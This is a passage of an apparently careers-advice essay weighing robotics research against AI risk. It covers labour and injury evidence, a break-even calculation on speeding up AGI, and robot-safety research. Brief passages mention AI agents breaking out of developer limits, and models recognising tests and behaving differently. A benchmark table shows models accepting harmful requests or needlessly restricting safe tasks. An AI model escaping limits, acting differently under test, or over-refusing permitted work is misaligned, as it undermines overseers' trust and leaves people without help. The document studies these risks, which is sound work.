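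European studies are more encouraging. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries, most of them European, from 1993 to 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and had no clear effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studied Germany from 1994 to 2014, using a similar method to the American study. Robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, but new jobs in services fully offset the losses. Most existing workers stayed with their employers and took on new tasks, so the losses mainly affected young people, who had fewer factory jobs open to them.

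Studies of single companies can make the effect of robots on employment look better than it is. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed about 55,000 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots. The companies with robots hired more people, but they took business from competitors, which cut jobs, and employment in the industry as a whole fell. A robotics company that points to a customer's growing workforce may therefore be telling the truth but leaving out most of the effect on jobs.

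The studies all show that robots displace some workers, but their estimates of how many new jobs appear elsewhere vary. Differences between countries may explain part of this variation, since German companies and their workers' representatives often negotiate retraining instead of redundancies.

### Why the next robots may be different

These studies all mostly measured robot arms fixed to a factory floor. Companies still have too few general-purpose robots for anyone to measure their effect on employment, and forecasts don't make up for the missing data. The consultancy Oxford Economics predicted in 2019 that robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030. Lambert (2024), in *AI and robots in 2025*, says that robots have spread as fast as the firm expected, but that its calculations covered only hardware and industrial uses and underestimated AI.

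The German result depended on services having room for new workers. A robot arm that welds car doors can't do the warehouse or hotel kitchen job that a displaced welder might take, but a general-purpose robot might be able to. Julian says that half or more of the labour in a car plant is delivering and moving parts, which fixed arms can't do. He hopes businesses will eventually be able to teach a robot a new job with a week to a month of data. If so, robots could enter many occupations at once, and displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

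There are also reasons to expect a slower change. Julian thinks a robot that does half of a job would already be worth buying, so people might work beside robots for years. Binder expects factories to hire more people at first, because companies would be rushing to build robots. He calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Those workers could demand good pay, but only until robots learned the remaining tasks. The employment studies can't show what happens after that, because no country has reached that point.

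### What a researcher can influence

An average robotics researcher has a small effect on jobs. Suppose robots eventually displace a million workers, and one researcher's career brings this forward by 53 minutes. In total, the workers would lose about 100 person-years in their old jobs. This figure doesn't measure net harm, because many of them would find new work and the benefits of robotics would also arrive 53 minutes earlier.

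Researchers have more control over what they work on and whether they publish it than over how others use it. Force-limited arms for nursing homes are probably less useful to an army than legged robots that can run across rubble with heavy loads. Once a method is published, a licence that forbids weapons won't stop a foreign army from using it.

Employees can sometimes change what a company does if enough of them act together. In 2018, thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. Skilled roboticists are scarce enough that a similar protest could work at a robotics company, at least for a while.

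Engineers also decide how a robot checks who is giving it orders. They could require two people from separate organisations to approve certain commands, or make the robot keep records that a commander can't erase. An army could refuse to buy such a system, but that would be harder to justify if the technology already worked and legislators knew about it. Voters and governments decide whether a country replaces its soldiers and who gets the income from its robots, and a roboticist has hardly more say in those decisions than anyone else.

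## What good capable robots do, and how to weigh it

The gravest dangers of capable robots are still forecasts, but some of the benefits already appear in injury statistics. Those benefits come mostly from specialised machines, such as driverless cars and factory arms. The student on the EA Forum hopes to help robots learn unfamiliar tasks, and hardly anyone has been able to measure how much such robots would help people.

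### Driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis are the best evidence that a machine can do a dangerous job more safely than people. Waymo's newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), compared crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel against police records for human drivers in the same places. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

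Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo raises the human figure for injuries because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

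The figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. They also cover too few miles to show an effect on deaths alone. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, so they would have only three or four even in 271 million miles.

Waymo has a stake in these results, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and scrapes too minor for a person to report. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small.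 The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

The cars still make mistakes that a careful driver would not. In November 2026, American regulators began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But there is now strong evidence that the cars have a much lower injury rate than human drivers, despite occasional bad errors.

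This is good news about robots, but most robotics researchers can't take much credit for it, because a driverless car doesn't need hands or the ability to learn new jobs. Also, about nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, where robotaxis are rare and the roads are often very different from Phoenix's.

### Dangerous work

Work-related accidents and diseases killed about 2.93 million people in 2019, according to the International Labour Organization's *A call for safer and healthier working environments* (2023). Robots could prevent only some of these deaths. Accidents caused 330,000, and diseases such as heart disease and cancer caused the other 2.6 million. *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases* (2023), a journal article with very similar totals, reports that injuries are falling while diseases that take years to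 develop are increasing.

The ILO links almost 745,000 deaths in 2016 to working 55 hours a week or more, the deadliest risk factor on its list. Robots would prevent those deaths only if employers used them to shorten people's hours. Dust, gases and fumes at work killed another 450,000 people. Robots could do some of the jobs that expose people to them, but the benefit might take decades to appear in death rates.

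Factory robots seem to prevent injuries. In *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, published by the robot industry's trade association, the IFR, the economist Jelena Reljic summarises a study she and her colleagues did of European manufacturing from 2011 to 2019. They found that the spread of robots was associated with a 4.3% lower rate of fatal accidents and a 3.2% lower rate of injuries. They accounted for changes in the number and type of jobs, so the improvement wasn't simply a result of having fewer workers to injure.

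However, the benefit appeared only in high-tech industries such as electronics and pharmaceuticals, while most injuries happen in low-tech ones. It also appeared only in countries where workers' representatives share in decisions, such as Germany and Austria. The size of the effect on deaths is uncertain too. In another version of the study, *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic link 10% more robots to 1.96% fewer injuries but only 0.066% fewer deaths.

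American evidence shows a similar benefit but also serious harm. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022) compares local areas and finds about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher. Those areas also had more mental health problems and more deaths from drugs and alcohol. Because robots put some Americans out of work, counting only factory accidents would make robots look better for people's health than they were.

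Robots can also cause accidents. The ILO warns of collisions, electrical faults and programming errors, and *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports that injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots.

Fixed robot arms can do little to protect the workers in most danger. About 200,000 deaths a year from work accidents, 60% of the total, happen in farming, forestry, fishing, mining, construction and manufacturing. Outside factories, most of this work is done where the ground, the weather and the task keep changing. A robot that could repair a roof or clear a blocked grain silo would need much of the flexibility that the student wants to give it, so preventing these deaths is one of the best reasons to work on general-purpose robots.

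### Care for older people

Japan expects to need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022, and many other countries are ageing too. In 2021, the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes with robots had less trouble keeping staff and employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. Many of these "robots" were sensors that tell staff when a resident is getting out of bed. Others helped staff to lift people, but none could look after a resident alone.

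The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at another Japanese home try a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a small humanoid. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he reports that the machines created extra work because somebody had to move them, clean them and supervise residents who used them. The two findings are compatible, since a bed sensor needs much less attention than a humanoid.

A robot that could safely help someone wash, dress and use the toilet would let many people stay at home for longer. It would probably improve their lives more than extend them, so counting lives saved misses most of the benefit. It would have to be gentle and extremely reliable, which today's general-purpose robots are not. Families and governments might also use it as an excuse to leave old people without company.

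### Laboratories, food and housing

Laboratory robots have already done useful science. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had carried out 688 experiments in eight days. It tested catalyst mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water, and found one six times as active as the mixture it started with. The robot used ordinary laboratory instruments, but people had programmed its route and movements, so it was far from a general-purpose assistant.

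Faster experiments don't always lead to more discoveries. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that an automated laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials, partly because the software had misidentified some of the products. The robotic work had gone reasonably well, but the interpretation of the results was weak. AI has become much better at analysis since then, which makes robots that can do lab work more valuable, both to people looking for medicines and to someone who wants to make a weapon without assistants.

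Cheaper food and housing are the least certain benefits. American farmers receive about 16 cents of each dollar spent on food, and labour accounts for roughly a tenth of farm costs. Even free farm labour would therefore cut food prices by less than 2%. Robots would also have to pack, deliver, stack and cook food before shoppers noticed much difference. Perlo and colleagues see shrinking working-age populations as a stronger reason for farm robots, because a smaller workforce could leave crucial jobs unfilled.

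Robots could in theory save more on housing. Suppose construction makes up 60% of the price of a new home, labour makes up 40% of construction costs, and robots halve labour costs. That would save 12% of the home's price (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5). In cities where land and planning permission are scarce, much of that saving would probably go to landowners. Building sites are also hard for robots to work on, for the same reasons that they are dangerous for people.

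### The cost of waiting

If robots will eventually save lives, each year of delay means deaths they could have prevented. In *The costs of caution*, Cotra and Piper make this point about AI as a whole, which they think could save countless lives and make everyone much healthier and richer. The argument is powerful because the people who die waiting never receive the benefits that everyone else gets later.

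Driverless cars are the strongest example for the argument. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Engineers could also learn from the early cars, and if something went wrong in one city, everyone else could still correct the mistake.

This last condition fails in the case of AI takeover or extinction, because nobody would be able to fix the mistake and all the later benefits would be lost. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that delay would lose an enormous amount of value, since a civilisation spread across the galaxy could support a vast number of lives. But he concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

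That conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will reach a very different one, since about 60 million of them die each year, or 0.75% of the population. If a safe AGI could prevent all those deaths, each year of delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom himself considers this narrower question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On that view, some delay can be worthwhile, but not an indefinite one.

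Neither argument applies directly to a robotics job, because delaying robots is different from delaying AGI. Someone could want AGI to come later and still want robots to make mines safer as soon as possible. These goals conflict only if robotics research brings AGI forward, or if the robots themselves make a catastrophe more likely.

### Giving little weight to speculative risks

Many sensible people would object to including extinction in the calculation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk from AI are too unreliable to guide government policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but there are no earlier AI takeovers to count. There is also no tested theory for calculating the chance, as there is for an asteroid impact. The estimates are therefore intuitions expressed as percentages,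 and they differ enormously among experts.

This objection is stronger for robotics because driverless cars have measurably reduced injuries, while any estimate of the harm from a robotics paper depends on a long series of guesses about transfer, AGI and alignment. The same paper could also plausibly make the world safer. A person who demands evidence before giving up a useful career isn't being careless, and this standard would have protected people from many false alarms about new technology.

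But treating an unmeasured risk as zero is also a guess. Nobody could collect statistics on human extinction, so a rule that ignored every risk without statistics would ignore this one however strong the other evidence became. AI agents have begun to break out of the limits their developers set, which is some evidence about misalignment, though little evidence about extinction. It seems more reasonable to give a speculative risk less weight than a measured one and see whether it still matters. For example, someone who thinks a year's delay would cut the risk by two percentage points, but trusts that reasoning only a tenth as much as a measurement, could use 0.2 points.

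### A break-even calculation

The comparison needs four inputs, all of them illustrative:

- L, the number of lives that capable robots would save each year, is one million.
- P, the number of people who would die in an extinction, is 8 billion.
- t is the fraction of any speed-up in robotics that carries over to AGI.
- r is the amount by which a year's delay of AGI would reduce the chance of everyone dying.

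One million is a generous figure for L. Road crashes killed about 1.29 million people in 2019 by the ILO's count, and work accidents killed 330,000, with some overlap. Robots would have to prevent roughly 60% of these deaths to save a million people a year.

On the earlier estimate, an average researcher brings robots forward by about 53 minutes (0.0001 years). The benefits arrive earlier by the same amount, which saves about 100 lives (0.0001 × 1,000,000).

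To find the harm, start with the same 53 minutes and multiply by t to get the time by which AGI comes forward. If t is 1%, that is 32 seconds. Multiplying by r gives the added chance that everyone dies, and multiplying by P turns this into an expected number of deaths:

lives saved = 53 minutes × L

lives lost = 53 minutes × t × r × P

The benefit and the harm are equal when

t × r = L / P = 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percentage points

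With t at 1%, the break-even value of r is 1.25 percentage points. If delaying AGI by a year would reduce the chance of extinction by more than that, the career causes more deaths than it prevents. For someone who puts the total risk at 10%, this means a single year's delay would have to remove more than an eighth of the risk. That is a lot, but not absurd if they think alignment research is advancing quickly and needs only a few more years.

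The 53 minutes cancel out. A researcher with 20 times the average output does 20 times as much good and 20 times as much harm, so being exceptional makes the choice matter more but doesn't change the answer. The answer does depend on t, which varies widely between kinds of robotics.

| Share of the speed-up that carries over to AGI (t) | Break-even r |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.5 points |
| 1% | 1.25 points |
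| 11% | 0.11 points |
| 100% | 0.0125 points |

Work on grippers probably belongs in the first row or above it, where the benefits outweigh the harm on almost any view of AI risk. The third row is closer to the student's plan. In the earlier example of transfer, a researcher had a one in 1,000 chance of inventing a general method, and that chance was worth about five minutes of expected progress towards AGI. Adding the 32 seconds from ordinary work makes t about 11%. At that level, the harm outweighs the benefits even for someone with a fairly modest belief in the value of delay.

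At the break-even point with t at 1%, the researcher adds about one chance in 80 million that everyone dies. If 10,000 researchers each added that much, the total would be about one in 8,000, and few people would ignore that chance of extinction. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon thought people could treat any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, but if each researcher may do that with their own share, nobody has to count the total.

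### What could reverse the answer

The calculation leaves out several things, and some of them matter more than the inputs it includes. The largest is the danger from the robots themselves. Let s be the increase in the chance of everyone dying for each year that capable robots arrive earlier, whatever happens to the date of AGI. The break-even condition becomes

t × r + s = L / P

Because s isn't multiplied by t, even a very small s can reverse the answer. If s is above 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000, the average researcher does more harm than good even if nothing they invent ever helps a chatbot. But s could also be negative if earlier robots gave governments time to make good rules while AI was still limited. The evidence on timing doesn't show whether s is more likely to be positive or negative.

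The calculation may also overstate the benefits. Most of the million lives would be saved by safer roads, which don't require general-purpose robots. If the student's kind of research would save only 100,000 people a year, a tenth of the harm would be enough to outweigh the benefit. AGI might also arrive before robots save anyone on that scale, and then do the remaining robotics research itself. If there is an 80% chance of that, the expected benefit falls from 100 lives to 20, but any effect the research has on when AGI arrives stays the same.

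The calculation also omits some benefits that favour robotics. A safe AGI would save lives too, so bringing it forward would have benefits. Nor does the calculation give any credit for preventing some of the 395 million non-fatal work injuries the ILO counts each year, or for making old age more comfortable.

This table changes one assumption at a time, keeping t at 1%. All the values are illustrative.

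| Change | Break-even r |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 points |
| Robots save 100,000 lives a year instead of a million | 0.125 points |
| 80% chance that AGI makes the research obsolete first | 0.25 points |
| A safe AGI saves 30 million lives a year | 1.63 points |
| Extinction costs 800 billion lives, including future generations | 0.0125 points |
| Each year of earlier robots adds 0.01 points to the risk | 0.25 points |
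| Each year of earlier robots removes 0.01 points | 2.25 points |

Counting future generations has the largest effect in the table, and 800 billion is small compared with the numbers in *Astronomical Waste*. If future generations count, a tiny increase in risk outweighs any plausible number of lives saved on roads or building sites. But counting them magnifies the benefit of reducing risk just as much, so it can't show whether a robotics career is harmful unless we know whether the career raises or lowers the risk.

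The sign of r is uncertain, as is the sign of s. Delaying AGI might give alignment researchers more time, or it might create an overhang. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a year's delay cuts the risk by two points and a 30% chance that it adds two points. The expected reduction is 0.8 points (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2), which is below the first break-even value of 1.25, so this person would take the job. If they were sure that delay cuts the risk by two points, they would turn it down, because two is above 1.25.

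## Choosing among roles in robotics and outside it

The break-even calculation compares doing robotics research with not doing it, but people choose between jobs. The table compares five options, using rough judgements about the typical case.

| Option | What it can add | Who hires or funds | Usual way in | How it most often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream robotics research | More capable robots, and skills for later | Robot start-ups, AI companies, universities | A PhD or a strong engineering record | The person means to move into safety work and never does |
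| Specialised robotics | Help for a known group of patients, workers or farmers | Makers of medical devices and machinery, universities | An engineering degree and knowledge of the trade | The machine works but too few people buy it |
| Safety research on robots | Better tests, monitoring and control | A few nonprofits, university groups, some large companies | Machine learning and some robotics | Robots become easier to sell while the worst risks stay the same |
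| Forecasting and policy on robots | Earlier warning and better rules | Think tanks, universities, foundations | Technical knowledge and clear writing | Nobody with power uses the results |
| AI safety unrelated to robots | Less danger from AGI itself | Nonprofits, government institutes, AI companies | Varies widely by role | The person is a poor fit or can't find a supervisor |

Specialised robotics is the easiest of these to defend. An engineer who builds a pipe inspector, a weeding machine or a surgical arm knows who it is meant to help, and can find out within a few years whether it does. Much of the work is specific to one machine and one trade, so little of it would help improve AI systems that have no body.

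These projects usually fail for commercial reasons. Regulators have to approve a surgical robot, hospitals have to buy it and surgeons have to learn to use it. A farmer won't pay much for a weeding machine that is useful for three weeks a year. A company that struggles to sell its product may relaunch it as a general-purpose robot to attract investors, and its engineers then have a different job from the one they chose.

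### Robot safety in late 2026

For decades, robot safety mostly meant stopping machines from hitting people. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language also has to notice when a reasonable request has become dangerous. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the engineer George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine if it goes into a mug but not if it goes onto someone's hand. He and his co-authors recommend explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several points in the system, and training data about safety. They also warn that safeguards designed for chatbots can fail when the same models control robots. DARPA, the US National Science Foundation and Coefficient Giving helped fund their work, so an academic can find money for this subject.

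Two organisations started in 2026 to build up the field. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, who had worked together at the University of California, Berkeley, launched one of them, the Physical AI Safety Institute, with a grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The institute aims to train researchers rather than employ a large team. It plans 12-week fellowships that provide a stipend, a mentor, computing power and access to real robots. Applicants do not need previous experience in safety research. The institute also plans a free online course for 2027.

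Häon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, invited papers for the institute's first workshop, scheduled for 12 November in Austin during the Conference on Robot Learning. The listed speakers included Vikas Sindhwani, who leads robot safety at Google DeepMind, and Marco Pavone of Stanford and NVIDIA. The workshop asked for four-page papers and welcomed negative results, which makes it a realistic target for a new graduate student.

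The other organisation is Convergent Robotics, the laboratory that Alt and colleagues are starting. They plan to test leading robot models in realistic dangerous scenarios and develop protections based on what goes wrong. They want to use real robots from the start because they expect models to learn to recognise simulations as tests and behave differently in them. They also intend to work directly with robot companies, since protections are of little use unless manufacturers adopt them.

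Coefficient Giving is looking for "general managers" to take charge of neglected subjects, including robotics. Applicants can seek funding through its "Blind Spots" track. Its open questions include how monitoring and shutdown should work for AI with a body, what controls automated laboratories need, and whether any robot component comes from a single producer that others would struggle to replace.

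Häon estimates that more than $18 billion has been invested in robot foundation models and thinks almost nobody works on their safety. If 100 people worked on it, which is only a guess, one more would add 1% to the total effort, compared with 0.01% in a field of 10,000. That is a strong reason to join, but a field this small also has few permanent jobs or experienced supervisors, and both new organisations are too young to have a track record.

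### Looking inside a robot model

An engineer can check a conventional robot's path against explicit equations for its joints. But a vision-language-action model contains billions of unlabeled numbers, so researchers have borrowed methods from language model research to find out what some of those numbers do.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, made the first attempt to do this with large robot models. Each layer of such a model includes a step with the output

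Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly the input x activates it. For each wᵢ, the team found the words it made most likely. If those words were about moving quickly, they put that wᵢ in a group labelled "fast". To steer the robot, they held fᵢ at a chosen value for every wᵢ in the group, with no retraining.

In simulation, activating a "fast" group moved the robot's gripper 27.73% further on average than activating a "slow" one. The team then trained a different model on recordings from a real arm and tested it on that arm. Activating the "low" group made the robot carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and had more effect than adding a word to the instruction. Activating the "high" group changed little. In a separate test of speed, the team measured the movements the steered model proposed, but the arm carried out only the unsteered ones, so the test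 did not show a real robot slowing down.

Häon and colleagues also warn that a group labelled "slow" might mix moving carefully with getting stuck. Changing the height of a toy penguin shows that some concepts inside a robot model affect its movements, though this is far from detecting a harmful plan.

Later research looks more closely at why robots fail to follow instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that simple tests could recover the link between instruction and scene from a model's internal activity more than 99% of the time. The model's failures therefore seemed to arise later, when it produced a movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) traces how π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 respond to changes in wording. If a model represents an instruction correctly but acts differently, a monitor might catch the mismatch before the robot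 moves.

A mathematically minded researcher might prefer control theory, which can prove that a machine will stay within safe limits. One common method uses a function h(x) that is positive when the robot's state x is safe, and permits only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

Here α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, where h is zero, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses the boundary. This works well when h is the distance to a wall. Nobody knows how to write h for a kitchen with a child in it, which Alt and colleagues consider an open problem. The November workshop invited papers on bringing such guarantees to robot models.

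### Testing whether a robot notices danger

Other researchers test models' judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal and Kalashnikov, 2025) uses tests built from real accounts of injuries to check whether a model knows, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child shouldn't be given hot coffee.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of responses from AI models, using 1,092 tasks based on single scenes and 540 based on sequences of images. The model had to decide whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also try to recover from a mistake or call a person. A response counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right option, identified the hazard and proposed a workable next step.

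| Model | Single scenes fully right | Sequences fully right | Harmful requests accepted in sequences | Safe tasks needlessly restricted in sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (7 billion parameters) | 19.6% | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 13.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 27.4% | 0% | 71.9% |

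Claude Opus 5.5 scored best of the 16 existing models. In single scenes, it chose the right option and explained the hazard 69.6% of the time, but some of those answers failed because the next step or the precautions were inadequate. RoboBrain, a model built for robots, went ahead with most of the harmful requests in the sequences.

The last two rows are the most useful to a prospective researcher. After Cui and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 40,000 safety examples, it stopped accepting harmful requests in the sequences. It also became far too cautious, calling for a person in 55.6% of the cases where it could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1%. People would soon stop using a care robot that called a nurse whenever it dropped something.

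A video generator made the scenes, and the models only described what they would do, so the scores may not predict how a real robot would behave. But the team trained its models on eight graphics processors and needed no robots, so a small university group could afford to work on the problem.

### Would safety research bring robots sooner?

Anyone who wants capable robots to arrive later has reason to worry about this research. A company can't sell a household robot that scalds people, so a researcher who fixes that problem also helps it sell more robots. A method for steering a robot without retraining would be equally useful in product development.

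Alt and colleagues accept that their methods could speed up robotics, but argue that choosing projects carefully and publishing only some results can advance safety faster than everything else. That is possible, but they give no evidence for it, and a new laboratory that needs funders and recruits will be under pressure to publish.

A safety method that brings capable robots to market sooner has to reduce the yearly risk enough to offset the extra time people are exposed to it. As a rough illustration, suppose capable robots pose the same risk each year for ten years, and a new safety method makes them arrive six months earlier. The world then faces 10.5 years of risk instead of ten, so the method has to cut the yearly risk by about 5% (0.5 / 10.5) to break even. A reliable way to stop a whole fleet could easily do that. Teaching a robot not to spill soup would do almost nothing about hijacking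 or AI takeover, so it would increase those risks if it sped up sales at all.

The objection therefore counts against some safety projects much more than others. Robot companies already have to prevent accidents that would put off customers, so an outside researcher will usually add more by studying failures that appear only after a successful launch, or protections that a company has little commercial reason to build.

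### Research that doesn't involve building robots

Forecasting and policy work suits people who know robotics but don't want to advance it. For example, Cotra wants a job-by-job study of how AI depends on people. This would be a good project, and it would need somebody who knows what machines can and can't do. The usual employers are think tanks such as RAND, research groups such as Epoch AI, and universities.

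In late 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a junior post of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, open until 31 December. The technical associate would study how robot learning improves with more data, build tests, collect datasets and help write reports. This is close to ordinary robotics research. A finding about which data improves robots fastest would help a government prepare, but it would also help companies decide what to collect, so anyone who takes such a post has reason to ask who will see the results first.

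AI safety work outside robotics deals with AGI more directly, and many more organisations do it. 80,000 Hours suggests government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and several university groups. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says organisations also struggle to fill non-research roles in operations, communications and policy. He thinks someone without an AI background can move into such roles within a couple of months by reading widely, taking a course, talking to employers and completing a project to show them.

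That is probably too optimistic for research posts. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes organisations that can't risk a bad hire because they have few people to supervise newcomers. They trust a recommendation from someone who has worked with the candidate more than they trust qualifications or even publications. Fellowships help because a mentor can watch the candidate for several months. For a young roboticist, a short project with a respected supervisor may help more than another robotics paper.

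Personal fit should count for a lot. Someone who finds alignment research dull will probably do it badly and may soon give up. But the student on the EA Forum might dislike one style of research and enjoy another. Someone who wanted to do theoretical robotics might very much enjoy proving that a robot can't leave a safe region, which has little in common with studying why a chatbot flatters its users.

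### Robotics as training for safety work

Many people would like to build skills in mainstream robotics now and use them for safety later. These skills are useful, especially for safety research on robots, which needs people who can get experiments working on unreliable hardware. They are less useful for research on language models, where years of calibrating cameras would help very little.

80,000 Hours hasn't published advice on robotics careers in particular, but its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, last substantially updated in August 2024, covers the same dilemma. The organization recommends some jobs that aim directly at reducing risk, but advises against most others, including research to make models more powerful, unless the person has great confidence in the company's leaders. It also thinks that what someone learns early in a career can matter more than the direct effects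 of a junior job. But it is wary of using this to justify harmful work, and recommends looking for the same skills elsewhere first.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, strongly objected to the organisation's guidelines in a 2024 interview, a few months before that update. He accepts that people can take real safety jobs at these companies, but he thinks it is indefensible for someone who fears AGI to help build it to gain experience or influence, because only a few hundred or a few thousand people do the most dangerous work and nobody has to be one of them. He is also sceptical of career capital in general, because he thinks people with real skills can find a way in without having worked for a famous employer, and because he thinks years inside a company change people.

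Mowshowitz's objection is persuasive for research on the most advanced general models, and 80,000 Hours has since moved some way towards his view. In 2023 it wrote that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would not be harmful, but it now tells readers to avoid most of them. The two also agree about many jobs in robotics. Mowshowitz thinks people who want experience can get it almost anywhere else that builds AI, and 80,000 Hours lists AI companies that don't push towards AGI among its alternatives. A firm that makes warehouse robots fits both descriptions, unlike a robotics team that trains a general model at a frontier AI company.

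In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch warned against telling people to join AI capabilities research just because they cared about safety. He feared that they would start pretending their ordinary work was relevant to safety, and that companies would end up with many employees who worried about the problem but almost none working on it. He still encouraged individuals to learn AI at a good graduate school, provided they admitted that they were there to learn. Few people could go straight into AI safety then. Students today have many more ways to do so, which weakens the case for spending years training in another field first.

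Influence from inside is an even weaker reason to take a mainstream job. 80,000 Hours thinks it should be a bonus rather than a main motive. Its *What should you do next?* gives encouraging examples of people who left OpenAI, including Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. But Leung had led governance work at OpenAI and Kokotajlo had done policy research, so their careers are weak evidence of whether an engineer who spends years improving robots will later switch to safety work.

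Someone who plans to train in robotics and then move to safety may never switch. Suppose they have 12 useful years left before AI can do the work. They could start in safety now, or spend four years in robotics first and have eight left. If there is only a 50% chance that they then switch, they can expect four years of safety work instead of 12, so the training would have to make them three times as productive to be worth it. If they have only six useful years left, they can expect one year of safety work instead of six, and the training would have to make them six times as productive.

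These figures are illustrative and assume the person could start safety work straight away and would be equally suited to it. Someone who would be half as productive in the direct route needs only half the improvement. But the value of training falls quickly as the time left gets shorter, and Todd reports that some good forecasters saw a 10% chance of AI starting to automate its own research during 2026. Short training therefore makes more sense than long training, and it makes sense to set a date for the switch before starting.

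Money can make that date easy to miss. 80,000 Hours says that high pay, and shares that employees receive only if they stay, can keep people in jobs they think they should leave. In its older review, it recommended keeping enough savings to live on for 6 to 12 months. Staying in touch with people who would notice value drift is also sensible.

### Choices for people who stay in robotics

Some people will stay in robotics because they love the work, have a family to support, or aren't convinced by the argument against it. They can still make choices that matter, starting with which project they work on. Research on grippers, hardware safety and fixes for one kind of robot is the least likely to speed up progress in non-robotic AI.

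Vermeer and colleagues advise designers to favour specialised robots over general ones, and to add an extra ability only when they can justify it, a principle borrowed from cybersecurity. For example, a gardening robot might have limited speed, and a robot for lifting patients might have a limited grip. They also suggest giving robots too little onboard computing power to run an advanced AI model, and using narrower AI to control them.

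This advice conflicts with the student's interest in robots that can handle anything. It also has a drawback, since jobs such as repairing roofs or helping someone dress need flexible robots. Vermeer and colleagues admit that inspectors would struggle to enforce restrictions on what robots can do. Limiting the onboard computer would achieve little if a powerful model could control the robot over the internet, so they propose restricting wireless connections too, except for a secure channel to authorised people.

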